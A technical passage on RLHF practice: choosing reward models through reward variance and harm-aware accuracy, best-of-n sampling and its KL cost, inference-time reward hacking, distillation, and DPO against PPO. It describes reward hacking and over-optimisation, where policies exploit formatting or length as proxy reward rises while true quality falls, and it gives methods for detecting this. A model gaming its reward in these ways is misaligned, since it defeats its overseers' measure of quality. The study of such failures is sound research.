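The team then used reward models across this range to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Training with the 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a test of responses to difficult user requests. The smaller reward models noticeably lowered the policy's ArenaHard scores and its performance in mathematics and coding. Their rewards were also noisier, so those runs needed a KL penalty and reward adjustments to stay stable.

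A gap of about three points on the benchmark thus came with a large difference in outcome. Size and accuracy rose together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers attribute the difference more to robustness than to accuracy. They observed that the larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better and were less influenced by style. In their experience, reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the one with the top score didn't always produce the best policy.

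Their main models also suggest that it isn't always harmful for the reward model and the model it trains to come from different lineages. The trained models started from Qwen3 base models, and the reward model came from the older Qwen2.5 Instruct series, yet this stage of training shortened responses and raised accuracy on coding problems. Matching the prompts seems to have mattered more. Training often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the team used only prompts from the preference dataset.

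### Why an accurate reward model can lead to slow learning

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt. Reward variance is low when the policy's usual responses get similar scores, even if the reward model ranks them correctly.

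Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C with equal probability, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Three reward models score them differently:

| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Gold reward after one step | Gold reward in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but flat | 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 1.002 | 2 |
| Wrong about A and B | 0.5, 0, 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.72 | 1.186 | 2 |
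| Wrong about B and C | 0, 2, 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1.091 | 1 |

Language models compute a number called a logit for each option and convert the logits into probabilities. With a step size of 1, reinforcement learning changes each response's logit by its probability times its advantage, which here is its score minus the mean score. Under the flat reward model, C's logit rises by 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.003. Under the second reward model, the mean score is 0.83, so C's logit rises by 1/3 × 1.17, or about 0.39. Training against the flat reward model takes about 85 steps to achieve what training against the second achieves in one.

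With a KL penalty, more training may not close the gap. If beta is 0.1, the exact solution for the flat reward model gives C a probability of only 0.37, and the average gold reward stops at about 1.07. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix the problem in this example, but with a real reward model it would also multiply the noise, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

The third reward model has the same accuracy as the second and almost the same variance. When the policy is trained on it, the gold reward rises at first because the policy moves away from A, but returns to 1 as the policy settles on B. Variance therefore affects how fast the policy learns, while what it settles on depends on the kind of ranking error.

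Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the average reward variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises it tenfold. This happens because low variance makes the gradient small, and the gradient can't grow quickly during training. They also prove that training against a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training against an almost completely inaccurate one is fast, provided the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to a response that is truly good. This second proof covers a simplified policy with a separate logit for every whole response.

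To test the effect in practice, they squeezed the gold reward's scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward model had 100% accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five imperfect reward models described earlier. Gold reward rose significantly more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could fall.

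After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, whether the researchers measured accuracy on the policy's responses (−0.28) or the dataset's (−0.51). These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it occurs.

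High variance alone isn't a good sign. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the model with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised learned reward the most, but gold reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

The best of the four reward models also differed from one policy to another. Variance depends on which responses a policy tends to give, so a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. A public ranking can't reflect this because it gives each reward model the same position for every policy. Variance doesn't affect best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters, which helps explain why benchmarks predict its results better.

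### Which ranking errors do harm

The example also shows that ordinary accuracy counts misranking two poor responses the same as misranking the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from the same group, sorts errors by their effect on training. Its analysis covers a single prompt and a simple policy with exact gradients.

Reward-model errors are usually harmless on responses that score below the policy's starting average. Training pushes probability away from those responses, so it makes little difference whether one of them scores 0.1 or 0.4. The exception is when the best response mistakenly gets a low score. Errors also do little harm on responses that the policy almost never gives. The proof of this second result is reassuring only for short runs, because the maximum probability it allows for such responses shrinks exponentially as training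 gets longer. It therefore doesn't rule out rare exploits that a long run can find.

Some reward-model errors help training. Suppose the policy gives a bad response 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and an excellent one 1%, with gold rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The mean reward is 0.32, so the mediocre response's logit rises by 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204 per step, and the excellent one's by 0.01 × 1.68 = 0.017. The policy comes to give mostly the mediocre response, and training can then stall for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, that response's logit falls slightly while the excellent one's rises by 0.020, so no other response displaces the excellent one.

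The same process also makes it harmful to mistakenly give a bad response a middling score. That response can become more probable and slow training, even though its score is too low for it to end up as the most probable response.

Shang and colleagues use this analysis to derive harm-aware accuracy, a set of variants of ranking accuracy that account for how much each mistake would harm training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the policy's performance after reinforcement learning. The correlation was still weak in some cases, so a good harm-aware score isn't enough to justify a full run.

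### What to measure on the team's own samples

A team can use a public benchmark to discard clearly broken reward models. One of NVIDIA's trial reward models, built on a Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode, scored 46% on RewardBench, which is worse than guessing. To choose among the remaining candidates, the team should take several hundred prompts from the planned run, sample perhaps 16 responses to each from the run's starting policy, and score them with every candidate.

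Measuring accuracy on the policy's responses requires new labels, preferably from the experts who checked the preference data. With 400 labelled pairs, a measured accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The best and worst of Razin and colleagues' five reward models differed by only about 7 points on the policy's responses, so 400 pairs will distinguish only reward models with clearly different accuracy. To compare two reward models with fewer labels, the experts can label only the pairs that the two order differently, since the other pairs can't change which model is more accurate.

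The team can measure reward variance without labels. It should first put all the reward models on a common scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. It should then check the variance for each prompt as well as the average, since a few prompts with widely spread scores can hide many where every response scores nearly the same. The team can compare the spread on each prompt with how much the score changes when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning. If the scores of the policy's responses differ by no more than that, the reward is mostly noise on that prompt, and the team should drop the prompt or collect comparisons for it.

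The team can also use the labelled pairs to estimate which errors are likely to do harm, by counting how often the reward model prefers the worse response and scores it above the policy's average for that prompt. Training will make such responses more common. This count is a rough substitute for harm-aware accuracy. Errors among responses scored below the average matter less, unless one of those responses is among the best. If the reward model writes out its reasons, an expert should read them for a sample of its correct verdicts, since ordinary accuracy counts those verdicts as successes whatever the reasons.

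None of these studies gives a threshold that applies to other policies and tasks. The figures are most useful for comparing candidates, or for comparing one reward model before and after the team adds on-policy pairs to its training data. Low variance on most prompts is a reason to fix the reward model or the choice of prompts before starting a run. Low accuracy with high variance is more worrying, because the policy will learn quickly from a reward that is often wrong.

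A reward model that does well on all these measures can order and separate the responses the policy gives now, on the prompts the run will use. That is enough to justify a short trial run, and the same samples may help to forecast its result. These measures are much weaker evidence about a long run, because the policy will start to write responses that the sample didn't contain. RRM-32B was as accurate as the judge that worked, but its reward kept rising while the policy got worse. To catch such a failure, the team has to test the policy during training with a measure that doesn't come from the reward model.

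## When is best-of-n sampling enough?

Best-of-n sampling improves answers without training by selecting among the reference policy's responses. It is often sufficient for a team that serves few answers or frequently changes its reward model. It is also an easy way to test the reward model. If quality falls as n grows, the reward model isn't ready for reinforcement learning.

### How far selection moves the policy

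The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n, provided that no two responses have the same score and the policy almost never writes the same response twice. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For an ordinary draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's density at u is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for an ordinary draw, and the KL divergence is the winner's average of the logarithm of that ratio:

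$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the winner.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores a new response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 99.6% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), the chance of success as measured by the reward model's scores. Going from 16 samples to 256 takes 16 times as much compute but raises that chance by only 5.5 percentage points.

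The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n almost always returns the better one when n is large, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 16 samples and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for paragraphs of text but not for yes-or-no answers.

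### When training becomes cheaper

Best-of-n adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a team pays for a training run once. Let T be the cost of training and s the cost of scoring a response, both measured in units of the cost of writing one response. Each answer costs n(1 + s) with best-of-n and 1 with a trained policy, so training pays for itself after this many answers:

$$\frac{T}{n(1+s)-1}$$

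The reinforcement learning runs of Wang, Du and colleagues took 600 steps, each with 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, for a total of 307,200 responses. Suppose that, with scoring and weight updates included, each response takes four times as much compute as generating it alone, so that T is about 1.2 million, and that s is 0.1. Training then matches the total compute of best-of-4 after about 361,000 answers, best-of-16 after 74,000 and best-of-64 after 18,000. A popular chatbot might serve 74,000 answers in a day, but an internal tool that serves 100 a day would take about two years to reach that number.

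These figures are five times higher for a team that needs five runs to find good settings. One run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, according to *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The break-even point applies separately to each version of the reward model because, as Ichihara and colleagues point out, a trained policy needs retraining whenever preferences change.

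Best-of-n also delays the first words users see, because even if a server generates the n responses in parallel, it can't show anything until it has scored all of them. The cost calculation assumes that both methods give equally good answers. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n matched or beat reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence from the original model, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from that model.

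### Why more samples can make answers worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how the right n depends on the reward model's error and the reference policy's coverage. The error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between the score and true quality over the reference policy's responses. They measure coverage with C, the ratio of a response's probability under an ideal policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the ideal policy's responses. A high C means poor coverage. If 5% of the reference policy's responses are correct and the ideal policy gives only those, in the same proportions, C is 20.

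They bound how far best-of-n can fall short of the ideal policy. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and without constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The C/n term covers the risk that none of the n draws is good, and shrinks as n grows. The ε√n term covers the reward model's mistakes, which matter more as selection reaches rarer responses. According to a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the responses that best-of-n returns are, on average, up to about n/2 times as likely as under the reference policy, so selection magnifies errors on those responses correspondingly.

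With C at 20 and ε at 0.01, the bound is 0.39 for 64 samples, 0.24 for 256, 0.34 for 1,024 and 0.64 for 4,096. The bound leaves out constants, so only the shape of this curve is informative. Huang and colleagues also prove that quality does fall as n grows for some reward models, so the rise in the bound is real in the worst case.

No method can guarantee a shortfall much below ε√C. Best-of-n with the right n comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit if coverage is strong. Coverage is strong when no response is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the ideal policy as under the reference policy. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition when correct answers aren't too rare. In the example above, every correct response is exactly 20 times as likely under the ideal policy.

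When quality comes in degrees, the ideal policy may concentrate on a few outstanding responses that the reference policy almost never gives. The guaranteed shortfall of best-of-n then shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error. Cutting that error to a thousandth of its size would cut the guaranteed shortfall only to a hundredth.

### A pessimistic alternative

For these cases, Huang and colleagues propose a method that limits how much selection can favour any response, however many samples it draws. A setting β controls how cautious it is. The method works as follows:

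1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which max(0, (score − λ)/β) averages exactly 1 over those responses.
3. Use that expression as each response's weight, so that responses below the cutoff have a weight of zero.
4. Draw new responses one at a time and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could have.
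5. Return the first response that passes. If none of N does, return one more random draw.

Suppose a policy has four equally likely responses with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With β at 0.2, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method therefore returns the top response 75% of the time and the second-best 25% of the time, whereas best-of-n with many samples would nearly always return the top one. Raising β to 0.5 is more cautious. It lowers the top response's share to 52.5%, which reduces the damage if that response's score is wrong.

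Drawing more samples brings the result closer to these probabilities but doesn't push the method further towards the top score. The best β still depends on ε and C, which a team doesn't know, so choosing it requires an outside measure of quality.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with 8,192 samples on questions with known answers. On school mathematics problems with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered the accuracy of the policy, Phi-3-Mini, by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers tuned β but not n. A team with the data to tune β could use that data to choose a smaller n instead.

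### Why win rate gives a different verdict

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by changing the measure of success to win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response is truly better than a new response from the reference policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misorders two of the reference policy's responses, which is one minus its ranking accuracy on those responses. On these measures, best-of-n with the right n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

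The conclusion changes because win rate ignores how much better one response is than another. Suppose one response is better than 99% of the reference policy's responses and has a quality of 0.6, while another is better than 99.9% and has a quality of 1. Returning the weaker one lowers average quality by 0.4 but win rate by less than 1 percentage point. In the hard cases in Huang and colleagues' proofs, a small set of rare responses, like the better one here, accounts for much of the achievable quality.

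Win rate is a reasonable target for a chat assistant that people judge by comparing answers, but a poor one where a few answers could do serious harm, because it counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as the same loss. A team whose model gives medical advice should care about the average quality of its answers, or the worst cases, and has more reason to select cautiously.

A team can't choose n from either analysis. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss from the reward model's mistakes grows roughly as n times its error rate. A reward model with 65% accuracy has an error rate of 0.35, so (again ignoring constants) the bound allows the entire win rate to be lost by three samples. Real reward models do much better because their mistakes aren't arranged in the worst possible way.

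According to both papers, too large an n does harm. Sriraman and Block's remedy is simpler than the pessimistic method. They draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by score. With M at 16 and N at 256, they pick at random from the 16 highest-scoring responses. Increasing N while M stays at 16 estimates the top sixteenth more precisely without making the selection stricter. They expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice, however, since a team has to tune M just as it would n.

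### Choosing how strongly to select

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing n. It uses a set of responses that have both a reward-model score and a trusted quality score, and first converts the reward model's scores into percentiles. Increasing n makes responses above a certain percentile, e^(−1/n), more likely to be selected and those below it less likely. At n = 16 this is the 94th percentile. HedgeTune finds the n at which this shift stops improving average quality.

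Average quality can have more than one turning point as n increases, even when the measure of quality is bounded, which contradicts the theorem the method relies on. Suppose that responses between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the reward model's scores have a quality of 1, as do those in the top 0.1%, and that all others have a quality of 0. Average quality is then 0.76 with 4 samples, 0.10 with 64 and 0.64 with 1,024, so the curve turns twice. The curve has only one peak if quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls, which is probably more common. A team should still plot the whole curve before trusting the n an algorithm returns.

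Khalaf and colleagues also tune a softer form of selection, which picks one of the n responses, each with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, a higher score no longer goes with higher quality among the responses the method returns. In one synthetic test, where the reward model misjudged only the 5% of responses it scored highest, the tuned version improved true reward by about 10% over best-of-n once n reached about 50. If a reward model gives worse responses higher scores throughout its range, the best λ is zero and the team shouldn't use that model for selection.

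Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend this calibration to several models at once, including the reference policy's probabilities. They learn a weight for each model from a small set of prompts with trusted scores, and a reward model that gives wrong answers higher scores can get a negative weight. Adding similar models helps little. In their bell-curve example, four equally reliable models whose evidence has a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

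### Testing a reward model before reinforcement learning

The same measurements can show whether a reward model is good enough to train against. A team can take 500 prompts from the planned run, have the reference policy write 256 responses to each, and score them all with the reward model. For n = 4, 16, 64 and 256, the team then picks the highest-scoring of the first n responses and has independent judges compare it with another response from the reference policy.

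This takes 128,000 responses, fewer than half the number in the training runs above, and no weight updates. It also takes 2,000 comparisons, which give a win rate at each n accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The judges can be people or a stronger model, but they mustn't rely on the reward model being tested. If a trusted model can score every response, the team can calculate the exact average quality for every n up to 256 from the same batch, as Wang, Du and colleagues did.

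The important point on the curve is where the judges' win rate stops rising while the reward model's score keeps climbing. If the win rate stops rising by 16 samples, as it did in the AlpacaFarm experiment with 25% label noise, the reward model already picks bad responses from the policy's ordinary output, and the team should fix the reward model or its data before training. If the win rate stops rising at 64, the team can serve best-of-16 in the meantime. If it is still rising at 256, a short trial run is reasonable.

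The team should record the average proxy reward at the point where the curve turns down and treat it as a warning level in any later training run. The KL divergence at that point is a less useful warning level, because PPO uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward. A separate curve for each type of prompt is also useful, since gains on common types can hide a fall on a rarer one. With only 100 prompts of one type, though, the margin of error is about 10 points.

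A good best-of-n curve is not enough to justify a long reinforcement learning run. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, the reward models built on Llama Instruct performed best in best-of-16 sampling but barely improved the policy under PPO.

Best-of-n can also miss exploits that a policy develops only during training. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model, formatting ended up accounting for 35% of the empty gain in proxy reward, but it accounted for none under best-of-n, even with 256 samples. At step 100 of training its share was still −20%, so formatting was earning more gold reward than proxy reward. Neither the best-of-n curve nor a check early in the run would have revealed the problem.

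Best-of-n always samples from the same reference policy, while reinforcement learning samples from a policy that changes during training. If the reward model favours formatting, for example, training can make slightly more formatted answers common and then reward answers with still more formatting. After hundreds of steps, the policy can routinely write responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. A team can repeat the best-of-n test from a checkpoint partway through training to see what the reward model favours among the policy's new responses, but this can't reveal behaviour that appears only after that checkpoint.

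### Distilling the winners

If best-of-n gives good answers but costs too much to serve, a team can sample n responses to each training prompt and fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring one. The trained policy then needs only one generation per answer. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n outputs this way for Llama 2. Researchers later developed methods that match the whole best-of-n distribution.

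With 10,000 prompts and 16 samples each, the team generates 160,000 responses, then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best response to each prompt. This requires neither a critic nor sampling from a constantly changing policy. The target is also close to the reference policy, because perfect imitation of best-of-16 would give a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats. Imitation is imperfect and can introduce errors, so the team should compare the new policy's answers with the best-of-16 answers it learned from.

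Repeating the process removes much of this protection. The best of 16 responses from a policy that perfectly imitates best-of-16 is equivalent to the best of 256 from the original policy. Five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576, with a KL divergence of up to 12.9 nats, although each round draws only 16 responses per prompt. One round is a modest step that the team can check in advance using the best-of-n curve, but after several rounds the policy has moved beyond anything the team tested and needs the same monitoring as a reinforcement learning run.

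## When do direct preference methods make a reward model unnecessary?

Direct preference methods such as DPO don't need a reward model, whereas best-of-n sampling and distillation need one to choose the best responses. DPO and similar methods can work as well as training a reward model first if the policy wrote the responses in the labelled pairs and one round of training is enough. Once the policy writes responses that nobody has compared, a reward model becomes useful because it can label them without more human work. Skipping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because DPO also implicitly fits a reward through the policy.

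### From the exact solution to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Write down the optimal policy, π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
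3. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the preferred response's. Both contain β log Z(x), so the constant that nobody can compute cancels.
4. Put this difference into the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss, with the trainable policy π in place of π\*.

The result is the DPO loss, where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

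Here the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), replaces the reward model's score. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the optimal policy at β = 1 raised B's probability from 0.10 to 0.45 and lowered A's from 0.90 to 0.55. The implicit reward is therefore 1.51 for B and −0.49 for A, which gives the same gap of 2 as the original scores.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get more weight. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, because the policy and the reference policy are identical at first. The weight falls to 0.12 if the implicit reward is 2 points higher for the preferred response, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 points higher for the rejected one.

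Most preference datasets record one choice per pair, and the DPO loss on a single choice keeps falling as the reward gap grows, whatever beta is. Lambert describes the KL divergence in DPO as fixed by beta, which would be true if the data gave exact preference rates. If 75% of labelers prefer one response, for example, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is log 3, or about 1.10. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, change the loss to keep the gap from growing without limit. IPO penalises the squared distance from a fixed target gap, and SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once its gap reaches a set margin.

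### Why the preferred response can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If training lowers the preferred response's log-probability from −50 to −55 and the rejected one's from −52 to −70, the gap grows by 13. With beta at 0.1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.24, but the preferred response has less than 1% of its former probability. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

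Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To show that it can happen without long responses or conflicting data, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

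| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly "Yes" in several spellings |

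The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state, the vector that the model computes from the text so far. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. In an invented example, the first coordinate measures agreement and the second something unrelated:

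| Token | Vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 0) | 0.90 | −1.00 | 0.70 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 0.5) | 0.05 | −2.25 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | 0.05 | +1.00 | 0.29 |

"Never" is a stronger negative than "No", so an update that moves the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes". The loss on the pair still falls as intended, because the model now favours "No" over "Never" by a wider margin.

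For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that flags risky pairs. To calculate it, they add up the hidden states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the fall, and worked better than adding an imitation term for the preferred responses to the loss.

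Two responses sampled from the same policy are often nearly identical, and such pairs are the most likely to cause displacement. A team that wants to use on-policy pairs for DPO should therefore sample several responses per prompt and label pairs that differ clearly.

### Direct methods over-optimise too

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had found in reinforcement learning. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of beta for each method. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

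With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, did about as well as their reinforcement learning formula. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a peak, but not enough to tell which formula describes it.

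With a loose KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so a team that saves only the final checkpoint can easily miss the best policy.

Larger policies over-optimised less. The smallest model drifted far and got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that in reinforcement learning, policy size hardly mattered but a larger reward model did help. The two results are compatible because in a direct method the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

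At any given model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's ranking accuracy logged during a DPO run had a clear relationship with the win rate. The average log-probability of the preferred responses was also hard to interpret, because as it fell, the win rate first improved and then declined. Some fall is unavoidable when the reference policy has already learned to imitate the preferred responses, since any move away from that policy makes those responses less likely on average. The only reliable check is to sample from the policy and have an independent judge compare the responses.

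The policies, particularly the 1-billion-parameter model, exploited length among other features. But adding a length correction to the loss didn't remove the over-optimisation, and Rafailov and colleagues say the correction may have made it worse.

They trace the problem to how little the labels determine. Suppose one labeler prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability. A policy that gives each 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 0.5% and puts the other 99% on a response C that nobody has judged.

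The labels don't determine a separate reward model's score for C either, but reinforcement learning adds a check on the policy's own samples. If C becomes common, the policy samples it, and the KL penalty lowers C's reward. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tested this in an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept responses outside the data unlikely, even though its reward model made similar errors on them.

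Xu and colleagues also claim to prove that every policy PPO can find minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some of the policies that do. Their example of a policy PPO cannot find depends on a response to which the reference policy gives a probability of exactly zero. Real language models give every response some probability, so a reward model could fit the labels and still score the unseen response highly enough for PPO to arrive at the same bad policy. The practical difference therefore lies in which solution training tends to find, and a proof about the set of possible solutions can't show that.

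### What theory says about the detour

A reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgments. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that DPO and reinforcement learning against a learned reward produce the same policy, however few labels there are, if two main conditions hold. The reward model and the policy's implicit reward must be able to represent the same set of reward functions, and training must find the exact optimum. Either method can therefore outperform the other only when a condition fails.

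In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when the models are too limited. They first assume unlimited labels on pairs of responses from the reference policy, and measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimal policy | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO reaches it, the reward-model route may not |
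| Policy can't | The reward-model route finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can win |

In the top-right case, reinforcement learning finds the wrong policy because the reward is wrong. For the bottom-left case, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, beta is 1, and the true rewards are 0, 4 and −1. The policy is too limited to distinguish B from C, so it can only raise or lower their probabilities together.

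B and C have an average reward of 1.5, so reinforcement learning raises their combined probability from 0.67 to 0.90. DPO uses win rates instead. B beats A 98% of the time and C beats A 27% of the time, which averages 63%. The implicit reward that best fits this average is only 0.51, so DPO raises the combined probability only to 0.77. DPO undervalues B because a win rate can't exceed 100%, so a very large advantage counts for little more than a fairly large one. The reward model distinguishes B from C, and the reinforcement learning stage uses the full size of each reward.

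Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is usually more limited than the reward model. A reward model scores finished responses, but a policy has to choose the first word, and the right probability for that word depends on the reward of every response that could follow it. The implicit reward in DPO has to capture this dependence even when the true reward is simple.

The same difference affects how many labels each method needs. Shi and colleagues study a two-token task where only k of d features influence the reward. They prove that with n comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink as (k log d)/n, while DPO's can't shrink faster than d/n once n is large. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates are 69/n and 1,000/n, so the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many labels for the same error, ignoring constants.

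The faster rate requires an estimator that searches for the few relevant features, which is impractical in high dimensions. The computationally efficient version has a guarantee of √(k log d/n), which is worse than DPO's when n is large. The proof also doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens.

Shi and colleagues then tested the predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. With between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage was larger with less data. Reinforcement learning beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward, but online DPO won when they instead trained only the last block of the reward model. These results match the table above, but the researchers set the limits by hand, so the results don't show which case a typical team is in.

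### PPO against DPO

Early comparisons of DPO and PPO gave conflicting results. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues suggest that PPO underperformed in those tests because its reward model was weak. In 2024, Xu and colleagues reported that PPO beat DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to competitive programming. They found that PPO's performance depended on normalising advantages, using large batches, and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one.

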